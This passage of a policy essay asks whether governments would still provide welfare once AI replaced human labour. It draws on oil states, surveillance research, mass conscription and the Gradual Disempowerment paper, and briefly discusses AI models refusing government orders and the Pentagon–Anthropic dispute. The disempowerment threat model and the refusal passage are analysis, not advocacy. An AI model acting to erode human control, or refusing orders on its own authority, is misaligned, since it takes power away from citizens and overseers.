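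The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) argued that growth will keep AI from destroying the American tax base. It started from a labour share of 57 per cent and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, which ordinary growth would raise to $4.9 trillion a year later. For revenue to fall, the labour share would have to drop to about 52 per cent within that year, and growth would make up the loss by the following year. Over the past 73 years, the labour share has fallen by an average of only about 0.1 points a year. This is a reasonable answer to people who expect a sudden budget crisis, but not to Drago and Laine, who worry about governments that have plenty of revenue and no longer need people to produce it. We also can't infer much from a five-point drop about a world in which machines do nearly everything.

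For now, governments in rich countries depend heavily on work. The OECD's *How much tax do workers pay* (2025) puts taxes on labour at around half of all tax revenue in its member countries. In 2023, the latest year with a full breakdown, social security contributions supplied on average 25.5 per cent of tax revenue and personal income tax 23.7 per cent. Some of the income tax falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. Among 29 countries where the OECD (2025) separated these out, employees' earnings supplied between 60 and 80 per cent of personal income tax in 15 and more than 80 per cent in nine others. Taxes on employees alone therefore probably bring in a little under half of all revenue. In the United States, personal income tax and social security contributions together supply 63.5 per cent of tax revenue, an unusually high share.

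There is no sign yet of a general move away from taxing work. Tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the rise to higher revenue from taxes on labour, after governments raised those taxes to meet spending pressures. In most of the countries studied, employees' earnings supplied a smaller share of personal income tax in 2023 than in 2011, while income from capital and self-employment supplied a larger one. This slow shift within one tax began long before AI could do much paid work.

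Tax figures are little help in judging how much paid work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how much freelance work AI agents can do. The agents attempt real projects that clients had paid for, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. AI has improved so quickly since then that this score is a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

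The index covers only projects that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, so it leaves out nurses, builders and most of the other workers a city depends on. It also measures whether a machine can do a job, but not what the person who used to do it can earn afterwards. A designer who loses her clients to AI but finds other work at the same pay still pays as much tax as before. If the only work she can find pays a tenth as much, she is in the position of the subjects whose ruler cut his spending from 100 to 1.

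## How the threat of revolt produces welfare in oil states

A ruler who no longer needs his subjects' work may still fear them. Oil states are the closest existing case, because their governments rely largely on oil revenue. They only partly resemble a world of labour-replacing AI, since Oman, for example, still benefits from training engineers. But oil rulers can choose more freely than Olson's bandit whether to share their income, and they have ranged from sharing a great deal of it to keeping nearly all of it.

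The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, counts income as rent if it comes from abroad, takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the government. Income from AI might fail the first condition, since many customers could be in the same country. It would meet the second once machines built and ran the data centres, and the third only if governments owned the AI or taxed it heavily.

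### Two opposite predictions

*Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) traces the idea of the rentier state to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government which could grow without taxing its citizens would be independent of them, and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers on the Middle East developed this into rentier state theory, which predicts mass co-optation. The ruler gives people schools, clinics, subsidies and government jobs, and in return they keep out of politics. But a ruler whose subjects are already quiet could save the money, and *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) notes that rentier theorists never explain in any detail why he would spend it.

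Scholars who built formal models of such rulers concluded instead that a ruler with oil should enrich himself and a few supporters and neglect everyone else. They argued that he gains relatively little from a healthier, better-educated workforce, and that educated people make more capable opponents. The example in the previous section weakens the argument about the workforce, because the ruler with an outside income of 900 still gained as much from roads as before. The risk of strengthening opponents is a more serious objection, and it was why Mobutu let Zaire's roads decay.

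The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith begin with the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. Suppose he has $100 million to spend. If 1,000 officers and officials can keep him in office, he can give each of them $100,000. If he needs a million supporters, he can give each only $100, so he would do better to spend the money on clinics worth $500 to each person. The 1,000 officers and officials would benefit from the clinics too, but they would much rather have the cash. A ruler needs few people to pump oil and guard the wells, so oil makes it easier to govern with a small group of supporters.

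A ruler with a small coalition still has to worry about revolt by people outside it. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe two ways he can respond to this threat. He can provide more public goods to appease people, or he can suppress the goods that help them organise, such as free assembly and a free press. The paper's tests indicate that rulers with income from oil or foreign aid tend to suppress these goods, while rulers who depend on their citizens' work tend to provide more public goods.

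Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, explain how a ruler can rob nearly everyone and still survive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two groups of farmers could remove him by acting together, and each group would gain 20. If the northern farmers propose a revolt, he threatens to seize everything they have, which is 15, and offers it to the southern farmers for staying loyal. The southerners refuse because they would gain more from the revolt. But if he also has 10 in oil money, he can offer them 25. The northerners foresee this and never propose the revolt, so the oil money keeps him in power without being spent.

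### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Each prediction fits at least one country. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea, and each man ruled for decades.

In 1971, 159 of every thousand children born in Oman died young. By 2010 nine did, compared with a Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea as a state where the president's small circle controls the oil money and hardly any institutions work apart from the security services.

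The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because its oil boom began only in the 1990s, about 25 years after Oman's, and Obiang had much less time to build clinics with the oil money. But by 2010 the boom had lasted 15 years, and children in Equatorial Guinea were still more likely to die than children in much poorer countries nearby.

### Why Oman changed course

Oman's own history is more informative than the comparison, because the country had oil for several years before its government did much for its people. Eibl and Hertog studied this period using the records of British officials, who advised the sultans and privately reported what the sultans said.

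Companies found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, under Qaboos's father, Sultan Said. He was determined to stay out of debt and regularly stalled the few schools and clinics he had begun. In 1968 he gave 75 per cent of his budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". His policy was almost exactly what the formal models predict.

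A revolt began in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow monarchies throughout the Gulf. Many of their followers cared less about Marx than about hunger and oppression, and they could see that people in neighbouring oil states were becoming better off. Sultan Said didn't change his policy. At the end of 1969 the British consul general doubted that Said would survive beyond 1971, and regretted the sultan's refusal to build hospitals and schools.

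In 1970 a second group of rebels attacked the army in northern Oman, far from Dhofar. Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said that July, and within days the new sultan ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies. The number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. British officials recorded that Qaboos understood how much his government's stability depended on rapid development.

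The sultan could fund both schools and soldiers as government spending rose from less than 80 million rials in 1973 to more than 500 million in 1975. He still devoted 45 per cent of that spending to defence and security. Iran also sent troops, and the army defeated the rebels in Dhofar by 1976. Welfare alone therefore didn't end the revolt, but British reports credit it with drawing some rebels back to the sultan's side.

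Said and his son had the same oil and faced the same rebels, but responded in opposite ways. Fear of revolt therefore leads a ruler to provide for people only if he believes that schools will make them less rebellious, and Said believed the reverse. Oman got its schools because people close to Said disagreed with him and were able to remove him.

Eibl and Hertog found a similar sequence in the other Gulf monarchies, where Arab nationalists and socialists organised against the ruling families in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1962 Crown Prince Faisal of Saudi Arabia promised better schools, health care and welfare, along with political reforms. He carried out the welfare promises but not the political ones. In Bahrain, welfare spending failed to defuse the opposition.

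### Why it takes both fear and money

Eibl and Hertog argue that the ruler of an oil state normally neglects his people, as the formal models predict, but pays for welfare when an organised movement threatens to replace him. Rulers without oil may be just as frightened, but they have to raise taxes or cut the army to fund welfare.

The earlier formula can illustrate this. It calculates the value of a ruler's position as his yearly income divided by the sum of his discount rate and his yearly risk of overthrow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a welfare programme costs 100 a year and reduces the risk of overthrow by a fifth, and that the ruler's discount rate is 2 per cent.

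| Ruler's yearly income | Yearly risk of overthrow | Value of his position without welfare | Value with welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 8,333 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 33,333 | 32,143 |
| 200 | 10% | 1,667 | 1,000 |

The rich ruler pays for welfare only when he is in danger. The poor ruler faces the same danger but doesn't pay, because the programme would take half his income. None of these rulers gains tax revenue from welfare. A ruler who, like Said, expected schools to make revolt more likely would refuse to pay for them however rich or frightened he was.

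### The test across countries

To test the theory beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog used an international database in which experts rate the strength of movements that want to change a country's political system. They counted a country as threatened once such a movement posed a substantial danger to its government. They also distinguished movements that wanted national power from separatist ones, which they expected to bring little welfare because better national schools are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own state. They classified countries as oil-rich if they consistently earned at least $500 per person from oil.

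The main method is a form of synthetic control. It uses countries without such a movement to estimate trends that many countries share, such as the worldwide growth of schooling. It then uses at least ten years of data from before each threatened country's movement appeared to measure how closely that country followed those trends, and predicts what would have happened without the movement. The estimated effect is the average gap between the predicted and actual outcomes over the 15 years after the movement appeared.

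The estimates below come from the results tables in *From Rents to Welfare*. Enrolment is in percentage points. Access to health care and schooling is scored from 0 (at least three-quarters of people lack decent basic services) to 4 (fewer than one in 20 lack them).

| Aim of the movement | Type of country | Secondary enrolment | Primary enrolment | Access to health care | Access to schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
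| National power | Oil-rich | +15.0 | +9.7 | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| National power | Oil-poor | −0.5 | −5.9 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Separation | Oil-rich | +0.4 | −8.9 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Separation | Oil-poor | −5.5 | +11.5 | +0.05 | −0.12 |

Only oil-rich countries facing a movement for national power improved on all four measures. The large increase in secondary schooling is the most persuasive result, because secondary schools are expensive and foreign donors have funded them less. The gains in access are modest, about a sixteenth of the scale.

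The estimate for secondary enrolment is based on only nine threatened oil states, and the one for primary enrolment on only seven. Some of the separatist estimates are based on just three or four countries, too few to support a theory. The small samples are probably why schooling in oil-rich states with separatists seems to become much fairer while primary enrolment falls sharply.

Eibl and Hertog also ran a difference-in-difference analysis, which compares changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere over the same years. This let them use each country's actual oil income instead of dividing countries at $500. Movements for national power were again associated with better health care, fairer schooling and higher secondary enrolment only where oil income was high. The main results also held without the Middle East and North Africa, so the Gulf monarchies alone can't account for them.

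However, people may rebel because their government neglects them, and a country that starts with almost no schools has plenty of room to improve. Comparing with earlier trends partly addresses this problem. In Oman, the rebellion also grew in the same years as oil income, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fear and how much from money. The estimates allow for oil income, and Said's budgets are good evidence that money alone wasn't enough.

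The effect seems to come from left-wing movements. Religious and far-right movements had no clear effect, although there were too few to draw a firm conclusion. Left-wing rebels usually demand schools, clinics and a share of the wealth, so a ruler can weaken their appeal by providing these things. If people angry about AI demanded their jobs back or the closing of data centres, an income from the state might do less to calm them.

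These findings seem to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who found that rulers with oil respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two pairs of researchers measured different things. Free assembly and a free press help rebels organise far more than clinics do, so a ruler can close newspapers while opening clinics, and several Gulf rulers did something close to that.

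### Oil also pays for repression

Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after strong opposition movements appeared, in countries with and without oil. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that oil makes rulers more repressive in general, because a government funded by oil loses very little revenue when it represses people. A government that relies on taxes loses revenue when it imprisons or kills a taxpayer, and the people who see this happen may become less willing to pay.

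DeMeritt and Young tested whether fuel exporters abuse their citizens more, using data from 141 countries between 1977 and 1999. Their index combines political killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment into a score from 0 to 8, where higher scores mean worse abuse. In an otherwise typical country, earning more than a third of export income from fuel made a score of 4 about six percentage points more likely and a score of 2 about six points less likely. Oil exporters therefore tend to be moderately more abusive, but only slightly more likely to be among the very worst governments. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers hold back because extreme violence provokes more revolt later.

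The study's result for oil exporters held up after adjusting for wars, protests and differences between the Middle East and other regions. A second measure, fuel income per person, gave less consistent results. The study compares countries that differ in many ways, so it can't rule out that some other feature of oil states explains the pattern.

Their argument applies even more strongly to labour-replacing AI. An oil ruler who imprisons an engineer loses the tax on her salary, although he may hardly notice. If machines did her work for less, he would lose nothing by imprisoning her, and the same would be true of a ruler with no outside income.

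### What taxpayers can withhold

English and American rebels demanded "no taxation without representation". Rentier theorists reversed the slogan, arguing that a government that doesn't tax people has no need to represent them. They reason that taxpayers can hide income, work less or refuse to pay, as most property owners in Kananga did. A ruler may find it cheaper to give them a parliament than to send collectors to every house, and the kings Tilly describes made concessions of this kind.

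Suppose that half the subjects in the earlier example stop paying tax. A ruler who lives on taxes loses 100 of his 200 in revenue. A ruler with an outside income of 900 also loses 100, but he has 1,000 left. Both would gain equally from ending the strike. Outside income weakens taxpayers mainly because it lets the second ruler wait until they give up, while the first may soon be unable to pay his soldiers.

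If the value of people's work collapsed, they would also have very little tax to withhold, and governments would bargain mainly with AI companies, as Carvalho expects.

The Gulf monarchies made a different bargain, in which people received schools and jobs but little power to defend them. Kuwait was long a partial exception, with an elected parliament as well as generous welfare. Eibl and Hertog think its rulers probably accepted a parliament because they needed foreign support against Iraq, rather than because Kuwaitis bargained harder than their neighbours. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended it for up to four years.

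### The dispute over the resource curse

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the political resource curse, the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Political scientists have written hundreds of books and articles on this claim, and Smith and Waldner accept that most of them support it. But they point out that the studies use different definitions, measures and statistical methods, so the results don't add up to one well-tested conclusion.

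Oil producers have also had very different political histories. Since the early 1980s those in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have remained firmly autocratic. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, were long-standing dictatorships until they democratised at the end of the last century. Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil helped keep Venezuela democratic for decades.

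Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think even that pattern is misleading because of survivorship bias. Small sheikhdoms with oil became rich independent states, while one without it might well have ended up as a province of a larger neighbour. Researchers therefore have few poor sheikhdoms to compare with the oil-rich ones that survived as autocracies.

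Most studies of health and education find that oil states do worse, but many of these studies compare countries with similar GDP per person. Oil raises GDP directly, so an oil state that was recently very poor is compared with a country that grew rich over generations and had time to build good schools. Eibl and Hertog note that a few studies avoid this comparison and find that resources improve human development.

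Equatorial Guinea remains an example of neglect, but this evidence weakens the claim that income from outside the population usually leads to it. Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals and is one of the five poorest countries in the world. Untapped minerals produce no revenue, so this figure is weak evidence of what a government does with rents.

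Rentier theorists also expected welfare to keep people quiet, but it hasn't always done so. The Crown Center for Middle East Studies notes that the uprisings of 2011 and 2019 cast doubt on core parts of the theory. Libyans overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 despite the country's large oil income. Other rulers still seemed to believe that spending could prevent unrest. In February and March that year, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending.

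### The workers that Gulf welfare leaves out

The Gulf states provide free schooling, housing grants and secure government jobs mainly to citizens, although foreigners do most of the private sector's work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population in those two countries.

The migrant builders and cleaners who keep these economies running receive the least from the state, while citizens whose work adds much less receive the most. This is nearly the reverse of what Olson's theory predicts. Rulers' fear of revolt explains the pattern better. Citizens could organise against the ruling family for generations, but a migrant who leads a strike can be deported the next day, and recruiters can find a replacement abroad.

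Fear of revolt gives a ruler a reason to support his own citizens, but not people in other countries. If a few countries earned most of the world's income from AI, a government in one of them might pay its own citizens generously to keep the peace. A Bangladeshi garment worker who lost her job to that country's machines couldn't threaten its government with revolt.

### Would the threat survive AI?

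In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine acknowledge the case of Oman, citing Eibl and Hertog, but give three objections to relying on revolt. First, fear of revolt can outweigh a ruler's incentive to neglect people, but it doesn't remove that incentive. Second, a ruler who has bought people off can return to repressing them later. Third, AI would give states so much more power that they could spot nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

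The first objection is correct, but it applies to most reasons for good government. A politician who fears losing an election may also want to neglect people, though the fear can protect those people while it lasts.

The worry about a return to repression fits the record less well. Oman's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet its government was still providing generous services more than four decades later. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare tends to last because cutting it gives opponents something to unite around. But this protection also depends on people being able to unite, so if AI let a ruler prevent any opposition group from forming, he could cut pensions as safely as Said once refused to build schools.

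So the case depends mainly on whether AI can stop people organising. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China using records of government purchases and local unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and unrest fell afterwards. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more of these systems. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more products, including some for private customers.

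Less protest doesn't necessarily mean less welfare, but Xu (2021) found signs in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance reduces welfare too. In Xu's theory, a dictator who can't tell which of his subjects are dangerous has to buy off all of them. Once surveillance identifies the dangerous few, he can arrest them and stop paying the rest. After Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This is evidence against relying on rulers' fear of revolt to protect people, and it comes from governments that still needed their subjects' work.

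The technology in both studies is much weaker than what governments could buy by the end of 2026. Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, but somebody still has to decide whom to look for. Newer AI systems can read millions of messages and pick out the people who seem to be organising others. Eibl and Hertog describe the Gulf monarchies as good at handing out welfare but bad at gathering information about their societies, and these systems would remove that weakness. The Gulf states embraced AI early, and Tech Policy Press's *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* notes that they already have a record of using technology for surveillance and for repressing critics abroad.

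There is still reason to doubt that repression will become complete. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions, despite living under more surveillance than people in almost any other country. The police traced many of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The economic cost and the spread of the virus also influenced that decision, so the protests may only have sped it up. But they show that people can act before the police know whom to arrest, at least when millions share a grievance and need little organising.

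Surveillance is also a poor measure of people's anger when they have good reason to hide it. A ruler who punishes complaints will hear fewer of them, and an AI trained on what frightened people write may wrongly judge them contented. Opponents can also use AI to find weaknesses in the government's systems or to organise in ways its censors haven't seen. Some will have help from hostile states, as the rebels in Dhofar did. A ruler can also lose power to his own family or guards, as Said did, especially if they think his policies endanger them. The next section discusses whether troops would obey an order to fire on crowds, and whether machines would replace them.

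A ruler doesn't need complete repression to stop paying for welfare, though. In the example above, a ruler with an income of 1,000 gains from the programme only if his yearly risk of overthrow is more than 2 per cent. If surveillance reduced the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, he would keep paying, but if it reduced the risk to 1 per cent, he would stop, even though revolt would still be possible.

Great wealth has the opposite effect. If AI raised the same ruler's income to 10,000 and the programme still cost 100, he would pay for it at any risk above about 0.1 per cent, because the cost would be small relative to his income and he would have more to lose. This may be the best reason to think that fear of revolt could keep producing welfare after people's work had lost its value. The argument assumes that the same programme would still calm people as the ruler grew richer, but the rebels in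 Oman were angry partly because they could see the oil wealth around them. It also assumes that he has no better use for the money, and he would buy drones first if spending another 100 on them reduced the risk by more than a fifth.

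## How the need for soldiers and officials ties rulers to people

Rulers have had to find people to fight, make arrests and keep the accounts, and any of them might work slowly, refuse or change sides. A ruler who buys drones to put down a revolt no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to do it. Olson's tax model leaves such people out: McGuire and Olson's ruler spends a sum, G, and gets order in return, as if soldiers and tax collectors were equipment.

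The need for soldiers gives a ruler a reason to provide for his subjects that doesn't depend on taxes. Losing his throne because a soldier changed sides would be far worse for him than losing a little revenue because a farmer worked less. He might therefore feed and school people who paid him nothing, if he expected to need them in a war.

### When soldiers refuse

In early 1917 soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on crowds in Petrograd, then Russia's capital. They mutinied the next morning, much of the garrison joined them, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced and jailed him, and the 38th took part in the assault on the city that June.

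A ruler can survive one general's refusal to obey, but probably not a whole garrison's. Olson's reasoning implies that mass refusal should be rare, because each soldier risks execution for a tiny share of the benefit. But soldiers live in units not much bigger than a hunting band, where each man can see what the others are doing, and one company's mutiny makes the next one safer. The threat of mutiny protects the public only if soldiers sympathise with the public. A ruler can weaken it by paying his guards well, or by recruiting them from a region that dislikes the people they would be ordered to suppress.

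### Schools for soldiers, or for obedience

Rulers who expect a war may want recruits who can read orders and feel loyal to the country. In *Education and military rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of this in data from European countries over 150 years and from a larger set of countries since the Second World War. Countries invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democratic institutions were associated with lower investment, which counts against the view that governments built schools to please voters.

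The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks rulers were often more afraid of their own people than of foreign armies. She studied primary school enrolment in 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015, and estimated that a civil war raised enrolment by 11.2 percentage points in the long run, from about 20 per cent before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government expanded schooling mainly in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan found that neither a wish to appease the rebels nor the needs of industry explained this. The politicians who argued for the schools wanted to improve poor people's morals so that they wouldn't rebel again.

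Her reading of Prussia is the most damaging to the military explanation, because Prussia is its standard example. King Frederick II made schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, just as the Seven Years' War ended. But he had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began and after a series of peasant rebellions. He wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals not to steal or murder, but not so much that they left to become clerks.

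The United States fits Paglayan's account badly. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of her book, notes that almost all white American men could already vote when the movement for public schools began to grow rapidly in the 1830s. The American Civil War also did not lead to the kind of centralized school-building that followed internal conflict elsewhere.

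Both explanations can be true, since a general wants recruits who are obedient as well as literate. But if machines replaced his soldiers, a ruler would lose the military reason to teach anyone to read. He might still want schools that taught children to accept their place, so Drago and Laine may be wrong to expect a selfish government to stop funding schools once people's work is worthless. Paglayan thinks schools so often fail to teach useful skills partly because they were originally meant to teach obedience, so keeping them open might not do the pupils much good.

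### Conscripting men and taxing the rich

Governments taxed the rich far more heavily once they had conscripted millions of men. Before 1914 no country taxed high incomes at more than 10 per cent, according to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Kenneth Scheve. During and just after the First World War, top rates passed 70 per cent in countries that had raised mass armies.

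Scheve and Stasavage tested this connection in *Taxing the Rich* (2015), using top income tax rates from 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. Mass mobilisation for war was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate. Giving all men the vote had no such effect. Inheritance taxes, which even a government with few officials can collect, followed the same pattern, so a lack of tax collectors doesn't explain why wider suffrage made so little difference.

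Scheve and Stasavage argue that people demand high taxes on the rich when they think the state has already favoured the rich in some other way. Under conscription, young men were sent to die while wealthy older men stayed at home and kept their fortunes. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax bill in July. In Britain, total taxes rose from 5.4 per cent of income in 1913 to 9.9 per cent in 1918 for someone earning £100 a year, and from 8 to 42.5 per cent for someone earning £10,000.

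Governments also had enormous debts to pay, and the rich had the money. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) separated the effect of debt from the demand for fairness by comparing places within Britain, which shared the same national debt but had lost very different shares of their men. He used the home addresses of the dead to estimate what share of conscripts had died in each of the 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For every extra percentage point of conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was largest among Conservatives, who had traditionally opposed direct taxation.

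Tchaouchev estimated the number of conscripts from the 1911 census because a bomb destroyed most of the service records in 1940. He accepts that debt probably pushed taxes up as well, but his results are good evidence that the deaths themselves changed how people voted and what politicians did.

They also show people getting their side of the bargain after the government had stopped needing them. Olson's miller couldn't hold the ruler to a promise, and neither could former soldiers without a vote. In one version of Scheve and Stasavage's analysis, mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in countries without them. In a second version, the figures are 16 and 11, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. In both versions, though, autocrats conscripted people and raised taxes on the rich less in return than elected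 governments did.

Using data from up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) conclude in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. They point out that rich people expect a war to destroy some of their wealth and so press for lower taxes. The owners of labour-replacing AI would presumably have plenty of resources to resist such taxes.

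### How railways made the mass army and missiles shrank it

For most of history, rulers needed only a small part of the population as soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In the eighteenth century, an average of 1.6 per cent of the population was under arms in wartime. Recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept bad pay, and officers kept them in line with severe punishments. A ruler with money could also hire foreigners, who made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Sweden's kings could therefore fight a great war without asking much more of the Swedes, roughly as a ruler with military robots could.

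Before railways, armies stayed small because they lived off the land they marched through, and an army of a million would have starved. Railways removed this limit. Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. After that year, wartime armies were on average two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution of 1789, although many scholars credit it with inventing the nation in arms.

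Armies of that size needed the middle classes too. Until late in the nineteenth century, well-off men in much of Europe could usually avoid service by getting an exemption or paying a substitute. Most of the great powers that still had such loopholes then closed them.

After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective, the share of people under arms fell back to about its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this result, because great powers have fought few wars since then. A country might also have both bought missiles and cut its army because it expected no large war. The railway result is firmer, partly because governments that expected war tended to take over their railways but didn't generally build more track.

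Military technology has shifted power between classes before. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripted peasants with rifles, and who soon lost their place in society. Rifles made the peasants more valuable to the state. He expects AI and robots to do the opposite by making a country's military power independent of the size of its population.

### Gradual disempowerment and the state

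Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to everything a state does. They argue that governments serve people largely because they can't function without them. Citizens supply labour, taxes and military service, and human officials use their judgment to interpret and enforce the law. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. This dependence protects people whether or not they can vote, and Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more than elections.

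AI could take over each of these contributions. If AI systems produced most economic output, governments would rely on taxing the profits from AI, with the consequences for public services that earlier sections describe. A government with autonomous weapons could mistreat the families its soldiers used to come from, with no soldiers to refuse its orders. AI systems could draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, until people needed an AI to understand the rules they lived under.

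This could happen without anyone planning it, because a state that kept its human analysts and officers might fall behind a rival that replaced them. AI administrators would be cheaper and faster than human ones. Rulers would also like that AI systems, as long as somebody controls them, don't take bribes, build their own followings or resign on principle. Citizens might get less crime and better services for a while, and elections would continue. But politicians would depend on AI for advice and to carry out their decisions, and they would find it easier to ignore voters or take away rights.

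Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could use one part of society to repair another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who used to fund the government would live on its payments instead. The policy would relieve their poverty but give the state more power over them.

Much of this is persuasive as an account of incentives, but the historical evidence supports it less clearly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan to describe mass schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. But her evidence is that governments built schools because they feared their citizens, and a state can fear people even if it doesn't depend on them.

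Rich countries have also tested a small part of the argument. They stopped needing mass armies about half a century ago, yet tax revenue in the OECD reached a record share of GDP in 2024, and much of it pays for pensions and health care. Top tax rates fell, and Scheve doubts that they will return to their post-war levels without another mass war. People therefore seem to have lost some, but not most, of what military service won them. However, they were still working, paying taxes and voting, so this is weak evidence about a state that needed neither their work nor their taxes.

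Human judgment hasn't always protected people, either. For decades, registrars in the American South used their discretion to stop black citizens from voting. An AI that applied a fair law exactly as written would have treated those citizens better. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the same AI would apply an unjust law just as exactly. The disagreement is then about who writes the law. Voters who kept real control of parliament might get more obedience from AI officials than they got from human ones. The hardest part to judge is whether they could keep that control, because no government has run without human staff.

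An AI system could also refuse orders, if its developers trained it to. Soldiers told to fire on a crowd each decide whether to obey, but copies of one model will probably all make the same decision. Whoever decides which orders the model refuses would then hold much of the power that used to be spread among soldiers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the United States shows how a government may react when a company tries to use that power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

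On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

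The government has a reasonable case. Voters choose the government and can remove it, but they have no say over a company's terms of use, and an army can't easily rely on a weapon that its supplier might alter. By the same reasoning, though, any outside check on military AI is a defect. A government that accepts this reasoning will look for suppliers who set no limits, or build its own models. General Xu's superiors had to find another officer willing to give the order, and in 2026 the Pentagon could likewise turn to other AI companies.

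### What still needs people in 2026

Governments at the end of 2026 still need many armed people. Drones can watch a road and kill the people on it, but soldiers hold towns, guard prisoners and repair the drones. Ukraine uses huge numbers of drones, yet it lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of troops. This gives reason to doubt Scheve's expectation, in the Stanford interview, that drones and professional soldiers would replace mass armies. Police forces also need people to search houses and make arrests.

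Office work is more exposed to automation. AI can translate intercepted calls, search camera footage, check tax returns and draft the letters that follow. Intelligence agencies and ministries employ many people for this work, and some have leaked documents or refused to cooperate when they thought an order was wrong. Governments still rely on human judges to pass sentence and on senior officials to sign decisions, mostly because the law requires it, but legislators can change the law. Teachers, nurses and door-to-door tax collectors in Kananga are harder to replace until robots improve.

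Even a heavily automated state would need a few people to direct its machines and keep them running. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, a ruler with $100 million and 1,000 indispensable supporters could pay each of them $100,000. If machines reduced that number to ten, he could pay each $10 million. Any of the ten might be able to bring him down, so he would have good reason to keep them happy. But he could do that without building a school or clinic for anyone else.

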